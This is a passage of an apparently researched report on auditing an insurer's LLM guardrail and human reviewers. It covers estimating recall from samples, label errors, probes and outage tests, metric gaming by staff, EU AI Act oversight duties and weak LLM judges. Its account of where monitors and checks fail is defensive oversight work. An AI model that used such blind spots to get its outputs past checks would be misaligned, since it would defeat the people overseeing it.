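Across this range, recall runs from 70% to 87%. The audit is therefore good evidence against a supplier's claim of 95% recall, but it isn't precise enough to distinguish a true recall of 75% from one of 85%.

The 3,880 is also an estimate. The insurer can't take it from the reviewers' decisions, because the reviewers read only about half the flagged answers and miss some of the faults in those. It needs experts to label a random sample of flagged answers as well. If they label 400 and find 72 faulty, the total number of faulty flagged answers is probably between 3,100 and 4,800. This uncertainty widens the range for recall only slightly, to between 69% and 88%. Most of the uncertainty in recall comes from the passed answers,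 where the estimate is based on only 13 faults.

The two samples also give the prevalence of faulty answers, which is about 4,860 of the 97,000 checked, or 5.0%. The 3,000 answers that the guardrail never checked need a separate sample.

At six minutes per answer, labelling 1,000 passed answers takes 100 hours. Labelling 4,000 would narrow the range for recall to about 75% to 84%, but it would take 400 of the 560 hours that the insurer's four reviewers have between them each month. The insurer could spread the work by labelling 1,000 a month and combining several months of results, provided that neither the assistant nor the check changes in the meantime.

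### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

In a random audit, most of the labeled answers have very low scores, and nearly all of those are sound. The insurer can instead label a larger share of the answers that only just passed. It then has to weight the results, because the sample no longer represents the month's answers as a whole.

Suppose the insurer labels 500 answers from each of two groups:

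| Score | Passed answers | Labelled | Faulty | Each labelled answer represents | Estimated faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.30 | 58,000 | 500 | 5 | 116 | 580 |
| 0.30 to below 0.80 | 17,376 | 500 | 11 | 35 | 382 |

The weighted total is 962 missed faults. Scaling up the 16 faults in 1,000 sampled answers without weights would give about 1,200, which is too high because the riskier group makes up half the sample but less than a quarter of the passed answers.

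In this example, the weighted estimate is no more precise than the one from the simple random audit, because most of the missed faults have low scores. If 80% of them lay in the tenth of answers closest to the threshold, taking half the sample from that tenth would make the interval about 30% narrower. In either case, the extra labels help in setting the threshold, because they show how many more faults a lower threshold would catch.

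The insurer should always include some low-scoring answers in the audit. An invented promise that the check rates as perfectly safe is the kind of fault that is most important for the audit to catch, and weighting the results can't correct for leaving a whole group out of the sample.

### When the audit finds nothing

Suppose the experts label 300 passed answers and find no faults. If the true fault rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so a rate of up to 1% remains plausible. The general version is the rule of three:

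upper 95% limit ≈ 3 / number of answers labelled

*Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Even if the insurer finds no missed faults in a sample of 300, the guardrail could still be missing about 750 a month.

Medical researchers use the same rule when a trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that "zero events detected" does not mean a treatment is free of the effect, and it advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule also applies to subgroups. If only 40 of the insurer's 300 answers concerned empty houses, the limit for that subject would be 7.5%.

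The rule works only if the people who supplied the labels would have recognised a fault. The gate that Zhang and colleagues studied flagged none of 100 conversations. This result puts an upper limit on how often the gate raises flags but gives no information about how often the assistant makes mistakes.

### Errors in the labels

Experts also make mistakes, and when faults are rare, a few wrong labels can badly distort the result. Suppose the insurer's experts find all 13 faulty answers but also mark 1% of the sound ones, about ten, as faulty. The apparent fault rate then rises from 1.3% to 2.3%, and the estimate of recall falls from 80% to 69%. A second expert can correct this by rereading only the 23 answers marked faulty.

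Faults that the experts overlook are harder to find because they could be anywhere among the answers marked sound. Zhang and colleagues had two people label the same 80 conversations without seeing the automated results. One person reported defects in 15 conversations and the other in nine. They agreed on 72 conversations, but seven of the eight disagreements were over real defects that one of them had missed. The insurer should therefore have a second expert reread a random sample of the answers marked sound.

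If the experts miss a quarter of the faults in both the flagged and the passed answers, the estimate of recall stays at 80% because the errors cancel out. But the estimate of prevalence would be 5.0% when the true figure was 6.7%. If the experts miss faults mainly among the passed answers, perhaps because they know those answers passed the check, the insurer will overestimate recall, so the audit hides the check's results from the experts.

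Replacing the experts with an LLM judge would save a great deal of time, but the audit would be almost useless if the judge made errors at the rates in OpenAI's test of its hallucination check. The judge would flag about ten of the 13 faulty answers among the same 1,000 passed answers, but also about 190 sound ones, so the fault rate would appear to be 20% instead of 1.3%. A judge with a lower false-alarm rate could still mislead the insurer if it resembled the guardrail's own model, because both might miss the same faults.

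### Correcting the flag rate for known errors

If the insurer knows how often its check makes each kind of error, it can try to work out the prevalence from the flag rate alone. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the method in 1978 for medical screening tests. The flagged answers consist of faulty answers that the check caught and sound answers that it flagged by mistake:

flag rate = recall × prevalence + false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence)

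Solving for prevalence gives

prevalence = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

The insurer's flag rate is 22.3%. With a recall of 80% and the false-alarm rate of 19.3% from OpenAI's test, the calculation, with an extra decimal place, is

(0.2229 − 0.1926) / (0.8000 − 0.1926) ≈ 5.0%

This calculation may not replace an audit, because its result is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If that rate were 21%, less than two percentage points higher, the same formula would give a prevalence of 2.2%, less than half the original estimate. Above 22.3%, it would give a negative prevalence. The result is this sensitive because about 82% of the flags are false alarms, so a small error in estimating them is large compared with the number of real faults.

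The insurer doesn't know its false-alarm rate nearly well enough to estimate prevalence with this formula. The 19.3% comes from 29 false alarms among 150 sound statements, which gives an interval of about 14% to 26%. The formula gives a prevalence of about 13% at the lower end of that interval and a negative prevalence at the upper end. The statements also came from a test about company filings, so the rate for insurance answers could lie outside the interval.

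Epidemiologists have the same difficulty. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the correction to rapid HIV tests of 225 pregnant people, of whom 12 (5.3%) tested positive. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, but its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, so it is compatible with anything from zero to nearly 10%. The false-alarm rate used in the correction came from a validation study with only 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive.

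A dispute over how many people in Santa Clara County, California, had COVID-19 antibodies centred on similar uncertainties. According to *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus*, the original team's revised estimates were 1.2% before demographic weighting and 2.8% after. One reanalysis gave figures of 0.27% and 3.21%, and another gave a range of 0% to 2.1%. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, criticise the usual form of the correction because it often produces negative estimates and treats the test's error rates as certain.

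Correcting a flag rate for false positives can produce a negative prevalence estimate, which some analysts replace with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this for an LLM classifier that wrongly matched three of 94 pairs in its validation set, so any flag rate below 3.2% becomes a corrected prevalence of zero. A reader who saw only the zero might mistake it for evidence that there were no cases.

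When a guardrail flags nothing, the formula gives zero or less, whatever error rates the analyst enters. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such a guardrail provides no information about the true rate, and that this information can come only from independent data.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) addresses part of the problem with an interval that includes the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. In one example, the judge wrongly accepts 30% of incorrect answers and wrongly rejects 10% of correct ones. When it accepts 30% of all answers, getting an interval narrower than ten percentage points takes about 200 labelled examples. An interval close to that width would be little use to the insurer, whose prevalence is only 5%. The paper also recommends using more of the labels on the kind of answer that contributes most to the uncertainty,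 which for the insurer means sound answers.

With this method, the insurer would still need to label more than 14,000 sound answers to estimate prevalence to within one percentage point. It could estimate prevalence directly, with the same precision, by labelling about 1,800 answers drawn at random from all those checked.

The flag rate can still help if it plays a smaller part. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes a method called PPI++ that starts from the labelled sample and uses the flags only to adjust it:

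prevalence = share faulty in sample + λ × (flag rate for the month − flag rate in sample)

The analyst chooses λ to reduce the uncertainty. In the insurer's earlier random sample of 1,000 checked answers, 50 were faulty and 220 were flagged. With λ at about 0.17, the estimate is 5.0% + 0.17 × 0.3%, or 5.05%. The adjustment can't turn an estimate of 5% into 2%, and it makes the interval only about 5% narrower because the insurer's flags are a poor guide to which answers are faulty.

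### How little a small test settles

Published error rates often rest on very few examples. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* tested its guardrail library on 29 labelled drafts. The reported rates imply these counts:

| Measure | Reported rate | Count | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 73% | 11 of 15 flagged drafts | 48% to 89% |
| Recall | 69% | 11 of 16 violations | 44% to 86% |
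| False-alarm rate | 31% | 4 of 13 sound drafts | 13% to 58% |

If the check had caught one more violation, its recall would have been 75%. At the insurer's prevalence of 5% and a recall of 69%, precision would be between 6% and 22% across the range of false-alarm rates. These intervals account only for chance, not for the fact that the drafts were deliberately chosen to be adversarial.

The test was more informative about the kinds of mistake the guardrail makes. The guardrail matches fixed patterns, and it missed a bank account number in lower case, a card number with dots between the digits, and a promise of reimbursement in words that weren't on its list. It also mistook a 16-digit order reference for a card number. A developer can start fixing these mistakes after seeing one example of each.

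*Persona Guardrail* (2026) tested guardrails for AI agents on 2,000 labelled messages. The basic version caught 747 of 996 violations, a recall of 75% with a confidence interval of about 72% to 78%. Adding a list of allowed requests raised recall to 90%. In a test with only 16 violations, the same improvement would have meant catching about 14 instead of 12, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

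### Probes, outages and record-only mode

Audits estimate how often the check is wrong, but they are slow, and a guardrail can stop working entirely between audits. The insurer can test the guardrail itself much more often.

A probe is a known violation sent through the live system. Every hour, the insurer's software could take a test account's question about an empty house, insert a prepared answer that wrongly promises cover, and pass it to the check by the same route as a real answer. The software would then verify that the check ran, the score reached the threshold, the system held the answer and the log contains a complete record. As with seeded errors, the prepared answer must not reach customers or count in the month's statistics.

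A probe could have exposed the fault that Zhang and colleagues found in the ordering assistant. The LLM judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 test conversations, but the gate failed none of them because nobody had connected it to the judge's findings. The gate failed conversations only for crashes, missing replies and breaches of certain fixed rules. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, it had failed 121, all because the assistant gave no reply. That count would have looked like evidence of quality control to anyone who didn't know the cause.

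The log should be checked too. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* built and tested the code that labels its traces but never configured the component that sends them anywhere, so no trace left the system. Looking for a probe's record in the log would have revealed this.

A failed probe shows that something is broken, but passing shows only that the path works for that example. If the check catches the same prepared answer 720 times in a month, the insurer has still tested only one fault and learned nothing new about recall on real traffic. The insurer should also send sound answers as probes, because a guardrail that blocked every answer would catch every violation.

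An outage test deliberately makes the check fail. The insurer can make the detector refuse connections, respond too slowly, return malformed text or reject requests because it is overloaded. Each fault should trigger the chosen fallback, leave an explicit "errored" or "timed out" record, reduce the measured coverage and alert somebody. Starting with test accounts is safest, since a guardrail that unexpectedly fails open would release unchecked answers to customers.

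*Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* reports outage tests of a component that authorises actions such as sending an email. The component blocked the action each time its rules or stored data became unavailable. The work on outages also exposed a problem in an early design, which saved every verdict. A saved block from a brief outage would have kept stopping a legitimate action after the outage ended. The corrected design evaluates the request again. The insurer's software should likewise recheck any answer it held because of a timeout.

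In record-only mode, a new check scores live answers but doesn't act on them. The insurer can see how many answers it would flag, how long it takes and how often it fails. The most useful cases are those where it disagrees with the current check. Suppose the new check flags 3,000 of the 75,376 answers that the current one passed. Experts label a random sample of 300 of these and find 30 faulty. Using both checks would catch about 300 more faults a month and raise recall from 80% to about 86%, but it would also add 2,700 false alarms.

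In record-only mode, customers still receive the faulty answers that the new check would have stopped. This mode also doesn't test whether the software will hold an answer once the check goes live, so the insurer should send probes again after switching the check on.

| Test | What success establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | The live path catches and records this example | Recall on real traffic |
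| Outage test | The fallback works for the failures tested | Other failures, and how often any of them happen |
| Record-only mode | The new check's flag rate, speed and reliability on real traffic | Faults that both checks miss, and whether the action works |

### Estimating errors without reading the text

An audit requires people to read customers' conversations, and some companies have promised not to do that. Faulkner and colleagues designed CorrectGuard for this situation. It uses a separate model to judge a guardrail's decisions. The model learns from public examples with known labels, so no person has to read the private text. For companies that also forbid software from reading it, a stricter version uses only a fingerprint of the text, a string of ones and zeros with random noise added.

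The study used about 46,500 texts from 13 public datasets of harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and harmless prompts. Each dataset served in turn as the unseen test set. Three open guardrails stood in for commercial ones and missed between 46% and 59% of the violations on average.

GPT-5.4, prompted with ten labelled examples, was the best at judging whether a decision was right:

| Guardrail | Guardrail's own accuracy | GPT-5.4's best accuracy in judging its decisions |
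|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 58% | 84% |
| Qwen3Guard | 68% | 79% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 69% | 83% |

The guardrail's own accuracy is the right baseline because GPT-5.4 would match it by approving every decision. GPT-5.4 found between 57% and 73% of the wrong decisions, depending on the guardrail and the prompt. With Qwen3Guard, however, two of the three prompts improved on the guardrail's accuracy for only six of the 13 datasets.

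GPT-5.4 returned only verdicts, so Faulkner and colleagues used smaller models to rank decisions by how likely they were to be right. Across all decisions, the guardrails were wrong 33% to 44% of the time. With the best rankings, a company could keep the top 24% to 36% of decisions with an error rate of no more than 10%. With the fingerprints, it could keep only 14% of one guardrail's decisions and less than 2% of the other two's under the same limit.

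Even the best of these results is far too coarse to replace the insurer's audit, because the study's estimated probabilities were off by at least 20 percentage points on average, while only 1.3% of the insurer's passed answers are faulty. The study also included no live traffic.

The insurer could use such a ranking to choose which passed answers a small authorised team reads, applying the same weighting as for answers near the threshold. The team would still have to read some answers ranked as safe.

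## Judging a guardrail from one month of records

The insurer now has separate estimates of its coverage, its check's recall and its reviewers' catch rate. To see how well the whole system protects customers, it has to follow the month's 5,000 faulty answers through all three stages.

### What happened to 5,000 faulty answers

Suppose first that the insurer has enough reviewers to read every flagged answer for the full three minutes. About 150 of the faulty answers were among the 3,000 that the guardrail never checked. The check passed another 970 and flagged the remaining 3,880. Reviewers caught 60% of the seeded errors, so they probably stopped about 2,328 of the 3,880 and approved the other 1,552.

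| What happened to the faulty answer | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The guardrail never checked it | 150 | 3% |
| The check passed it | 970 | 19% |
| A reviewer approved it | 1,552 | 31% |
| A reviewer stopped it | 2,328 | 47% |

The share stopped is the product of the three rates:

share stopped = coverage × recall × catch rate = 0.97 × 0.80 × 0.60 ≈ 0.47

The other 2,672 faulty answers reached customers.

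The company states that it checks every answer and that a person reviews every doubtful one. The first claim is false, because 3,000 answers had no completed check. The second is true if "doubtful" means "flagged", but a customer reading it would be unlikely to realize that a false promise about her cover had a more than 50% chance of reaching her.

The 47% estimate depends on reviewers catching real faults as often as seeded ones. If most real faults are invented promises, which reviewers miss more often than wrong figures, the catch rate could be 48% and the share of faults stopped could be 37%. If reviewers recognised some of the seeds and caught only 39% of the rest, the share stopped would be about 30%. Even with realistic seeds, sampling error leaves a range of roughly 39% to 54%, because the insurer estimated both recall and the catch rate from samples.

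With only four reviewers, the result is much worse. They read 11,200 of the flagged answers, including about 2,010 faulty ones, and stopped about 1,206 of those faulty answers. If a timer released the flagged answers they didn't read, the arrangement stopped 24% of all faulty answers, and the second half of the company's statement was false too.

### Which repair helps most

The insurer can recompute the chain with one rate changed at a time. The table again supposes that reviewers read every flagged answer.

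| Change | Faulty answers stopped | Share | Extra cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,328 | 47% | None |
| Coverage rises to 100% | 2,400 | 48% | About 670 flags, or 33 hours of review |
| Recall rises to 90% | 2,619 | 52% | At least 485 flags, or 24 hours |
| Catch rate rises to 90% | 3,492 | 70% | No flags, but 360 hours if each review takes a minute longer |

Better human review helps most because reviewers miss the largest share of the faults that reach them. All three changes together would stop 4,050 faulty answers, or 81%.

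The extra review work needed to raise recall depends on how the insurer raises it. The estimate of 485 extra flags is for a better check with the same false-alarm rate. If the insurer instead lowered its threshold to 0.30, it would add 17,376 flags and about 870 hours of review, enough work for six more people, and recall would reach only about 88%.

A higher catch rate can also come with more rejections of sound answers, which the catch rate doesn't measure. In the signal detection example, a reviewer who caught 60% of faulty answers rejected 4% of sound ones. If she raised her catch rate to 90% only by rejecting more readily, she would reject about 24% of sound answers, or about 3,500 more across all the flagged answers. A link to the exact policy paragraph might avoid this, and the insurer can test that with seeded errors before it pays for longer reviews.

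Full coverage brings the smallest gain, but the insurer shouldn't put it off for that reason. It is cheap, the company has promised it, and an outage could make coverage much worse next month.

With four reviewers, the order changes. If they took four minutes over each answer and caught 90% of the faults, they would read only 8,400 answers and stop about 1,360 faulty ones, about 150 more than they stop now. Paying for another 520 hours of review at the present pace would raise the number of faulty answers stopped from 1,206 to 2,328. At the costs assumed earlier, the extra hours would cost about £21,000 and prevent about £112,000 in losses.

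### Patterns across several records

A change in one measure usually has several possible causes, and a second measure can rule some of them out.

| Pattern | Likely causes | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Steady flag rate, changed score distribution | New questions from customers, a new model behind the assistant, a change to the check | Rescore stored answers, then label some from the group that grew |
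| More flags, shorter reviews | Overloaded reviewers, or more flags that are obviously false alarms | Compare catch rates on seeded errors before and after |
| Every citation resolves, few claims have support | Real but irrelevant citations, a poor search, passages missing from the log | Have experts read some of the unsupported claims against the full policy |
| No errors ever logged | Failures recorded as passes, errors that never leave the system, very rarely a faultless check | Make the check fail on purpose and look for the record |
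| High catch rate on seeds, almost no overrides | Recognisable seeds, or a queue with few real faults | Have experts label a random sample of approved answers |

The second pattern can result from workload alone. If the number of flags rose to 28,000 and the four reviewers tried to read every flagged answer, they would have 72 seconds for each, too little to read the burst-pipe answer and its two policy sections. Blaming the reviewers for the fall in review time would not help.

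A month without logged errors is suspicious because few systems could achieve it. By the rule of three, no errors in 100,000 checks would imply a true error rate of at most about 3 in 100,000. That would be unusually low for a check that calls a language model, since the call can time out, return malformed text or exceed its quota.

Companies often learn that their logs are missing only when someone asks for them. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, Brandy Wityak of the security firm LevelBlue describes investigations into employees' use of unapproved AI tools. Many times, her team asked for logs and was told three days later that the organisation couldn't find them or had never stored them. Some organisations wrongly believed they were recording certain events. Wityak gives no count, and her firm sells help with such incidents,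 but a deliberate outage test would let the insurer find the same problem before it needed the records.

### How an auditor separates design from operation

To examine a control's design, an auditor asks whether it would work if everyone followed it. The Mondaq commentary lists eight elements to look for: trigger, actor, information, authority, timing, evidence, response and feedback. At the insurer, a score of 0.80 triggers the review, and one of the four reviewers carries it out. She needs to see both the policy and the answer, and she must be able to reject the answer before the customer receives it. If her screen shows only the answer and a score, the design is unsound even if she faithfully reviews every item.

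An auditor can examine the control's design in a day by following the burst-pipe answer from the customer's question to the reviewer's decision. This shows that the control can work, but the auditor needs a sample of answers from the whole month to learn whether it worked throughout.

As in the daily reconciliation, the sample has to come from a list of answers that doesn't depend on the guardrail's log. It also has to be large enough. If the guardrail checks 97% of answers, a random sample of 25 has a 47% chance of containing no unchecked answer. With a sample of 100, that chance falls to about 5%.

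An outsider, such as a regulator or a business customer, should ask for raw counts with their denominators. "98% of checks completed" may refer only to checks that left a record. A catch rate of 60% is much weaker evidence if it comes from 20 seeded errors than from 200. The records should give the number of answers, completed checks, flags, reviews and overrides, along with the results of the seeded errors and the audit of passed answers, so that the outsider can reconstruct the whole process.

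The company should also provide a dated history of changes to the assistant's model, the check, the threshold and the policy documents. If the threshold changed on the 15th, a precision figure for the whole month describes neither setting.

Failed probes are often more informative than successful ones. For each failure, the outsider should ask how long it lasted, how many answers went out unchecked and what the company did about it. A year without failures may mean that the guardrail is dependable or that the probe cannot fail, and an outage test can help tell which.

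Finally, the outsider needs to know how the company drew and labelled its samples, including who chose the answers, which list they came from, whether the labellers could see the scores, and how many answers the company dropped afterwards.

A company may be reluctant to keep such a frank record. In the same Help Net Security interview, Wityak says she has seen organisations write down that they needed a control and then fail to introduce it, which hurt them with regulators and affected their insurance cover. She still doesn't recommend writing less. A company that postpones a repair should record why, what protects people in the meantime and when it will reconsider. The insurer could record that four reviewers cannot read the whole queue and that it has chosen a timer for now, along with the date it will decide whether to hire more people.

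### When a measure becomes a target

People who know that a number affects their pay or reputation will find ways to improve the number. This often goes by the name of Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Every measure the insurer uses has an easy route to a better result that does nothing for customers:

| Measure used as a target | Easy way to improve it | Measure to pair with it |
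|---|---|---|
| Number of flags | Lower the threshold | Precision |
| Precision | Raise the threshold | Faults in a random sample of passed answers |
| Coverage | Switch to a faster but weaker check | Recall |
| Review rate | Approve answers without reading them | Catch rate on seeded errors |
| Catch rate | Reject anything suspicious | Share of sound answers rejected |
| Citations that resolve | Cite the same real section every time | Share of claims with support |

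In each pair, the easy way to improve the first measure tends to make the second worse. For example, a manager with a precision target might raise the threshold until the check flags only 11,200 answers. If those contain 70% of the faulty answers it used to flag, precision rises from 18% to 24%, but recall falls from 80% to 56%. Someone who saw only the precision figures would think the check had improved.

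Pairing two measures works less well when one is much noisier than the other. The insurer can count flags exactly every day, but from its monthly audit it can only estimate that recall is between 69% and 88%. A manager could therefore raise the threshold a little each month, and the loss of recall would stay hidden for some time. Combining several months of audits would reveal a slow decline, but only after customers had received more faulty answers.

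The same team can also improve both numbers in a pair by planting easy seeds or labelling doubtful answers as sound. Someone whose pay doesn't depend on the results should therefore choose the seeds, draw the samples and settle disagreements over labels.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The strictest duties in the AI Act apply to high-risk systems, and the insurer's assistant is probably not one. The high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III include risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The assistant answers questions about the terms of a home policy, which is a different use. If the insurer began using it to set health premiums, those duties would apply, and adding a human reviewer might not change that. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) describes draft European Commission guidance on recruitment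 and other employment uses, under which a system can still be high-risk when a person formally makes the final decision.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. The regulation's recitals, which explain the reasons for the law, mention delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Legal 500 points out that the new dates are fixed, so they will apply even if the standards are late again. The Omnibus mainly moved deadlines and simplified procedures, and National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes the core requirements as unchanged.

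Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, contains the current wording of the four articles that matter most here. The Act distinguishes providers, who develop a system or put their name on it, from deployers, who use it. An insurer that builds its own system can be both.

| Article | What it requires | What it does not require anyone to measure |
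|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime | The share of outputs with a complete record |
| 14 | People can oversee the system effectively, override its output and stop it | The share of faults that they catch |
| 19 | Providers keep the logs they control for at least six months | Gaps in those logs |
| 26 | Deployers give oversight to competent, trained people with authority and support, monitor the system, and keep the logs they control for at least six months | Review times, override rates or catch rates |

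Article 12 describes what the logs are for, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system in use, but sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* lists those contents, which include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. No comparable list exists for a system that prices health insurance. For remote biometric identification, Article 14 also generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

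Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, but it does not require anyone to test whether they resist it. Still, a regulator could argue that a reviewer with only 93 seconds for each answer is not overseeing the system effectively, and that the deployer has not given her the "necessary support" under Article 26. Her results on seeded errors would be useful evidence for either the regulator or the deployer.

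The six-month minimum could be too short for a mistake like the one about the burst pipe. Financial institutions subject to governance rules under EU financial services law must keep these logs with the records those rules require. For these deployers, complying with the governance rules also fulfils the AI Act's general duty to monitor the system.

Article 15 comes closer to requiring measurement. Providers must declare their system's accuracy and the relevant metrics in its instructions, but the article sets no minimum figure and doesn't name a metric. From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent. A recital lists "runtime prompt guardrails" among the possible safeguards. It treats safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably" prevent such material or sufficiently reduce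 the risk. Meeting that standard takes evidence of a result, but the recital doesn't name a metric either.

Under another transitional rule, the Act applies to a high-risk system already in use before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company might therefore hesitate to redesign a weak system, even if the new design would protect customers better. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and have until August 2030 to comply.

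How to meet the logging duty is open to interpretation. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, which predates the Omnibus, suggests logging the model's outputs and checking for drift, meaning changes in the data over time. An insurer could do both and still not know that its guardrail misses a fifth of the faulty answers.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough when people and AI systems work together. It proposes also recording when authority passed between them, when a person exercised oversight, how mistakes were repaired and who owned the final decision. One of its two examples is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for its chatbot's wrong advice about bereavement fares. The proposal rests on the paper's own interpretation of the law, but these records would give an investigator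 much of the information in the insurer's review records.

### Suspending a model when its scores fall

A company could also use its measurements to choose models automatically. *Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) presents govllm, free software that does this. After a model answers a user, one or more small language models act as judges and score the answer on criteria such as privacy and transparency. The software combines the scores into a weighted average. It also stops sending requests to a model that falls below the minimum set for any criterion.

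A new model is first tested on a set of prompts, and a person must then approve it before it serves users. If its score later drops below a set threshold, the software suspends it until someone re-evaluates it. When several judges' scores for the same answer differ by more than a set amount, the design calls for a person to decide instead of relying on the average.

This could protect customers much sooner than a monthly audit if the scores are right. Dussert tested four judges on 49 cases with known answers. Each case had four yes-or-no questions, and Dussert changed their order to see whether that affected the results.

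| Judge | Agreement with the known answers, original order | Average over three orders | Explanations that clearly fit the judge's own score |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi4-mini | 71.9% | 69.1% | 91.6% |
| gemma3:4b | 65.8% | 66.3% | 69.1% |
| qwen3:1.7b | 65.3% | 60.2% | 92.6% |
| mistral:7b | 51.5% | 51.5% | 92.7% |

Tossing a coin would produce agreement of about 50%, and the last judge did hardly better. Yet its explanations fitted its scores more often than any other judge's, and the order of the questions made no difference to its overall agreement. Dussert separates reliability, which is consistency, from validity, which is whether the judge detects real violations. A judge that approved everything would be "perfectly reliable and entirely invalid". The best judge's agreement on privacy questions fell from 77.5% to 52.5% when the same four questions came in a different order.

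Judges this weak would also hide real changes. Suppose a judge is right 69% of the time on both compliant and faulty answers, and the true share of compliant answers falls from 95% to 85%. The judge's approval rate falls only from about 67% to 63%. If the judge is right 51.5% of the time, its approval rate falls by only 0.3 percentage points. A change in the judge itself, like the vendor's upgrade at MagicSchool, could easily shift the approval rate by more than that, and the software would suspend a model that had not got worse.

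Assigning each criterion to the judge that did best on it raised agreement to 72.6%. That figure is probably too high, because Dussert chose the judges and measured the result on the same cases. The test is also so small that Dussert puts the uncertainty for a single criterion at about 30 percentage points either way, and Dussert notes that experts have yet to validate the cases. All four judges were small models that run on a laptop, so larger ones may do better. Nobody has yet tested the automatic suspension on live traffic.

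The scores can also have gaps. In govllm, the user's interface requests the evaluation after the answer arrives, so the evaluation cannot stop that answer. If the interface fails to send the request, the answer gets no score. A company using the software would need to reconcile answers with scores, as the insurer does with its checks.

People have to check the judges. Before accepting a suspension, the insurer could have the judges rescore old stored answers and compare the new scores with experts' labels. If the scores match the labels less often than they used to, the judges have changed, and the model may be fine. The insurer should also run this comparison on a fixed schedule, because a judge that has become too lenient will never trigger a suspension.
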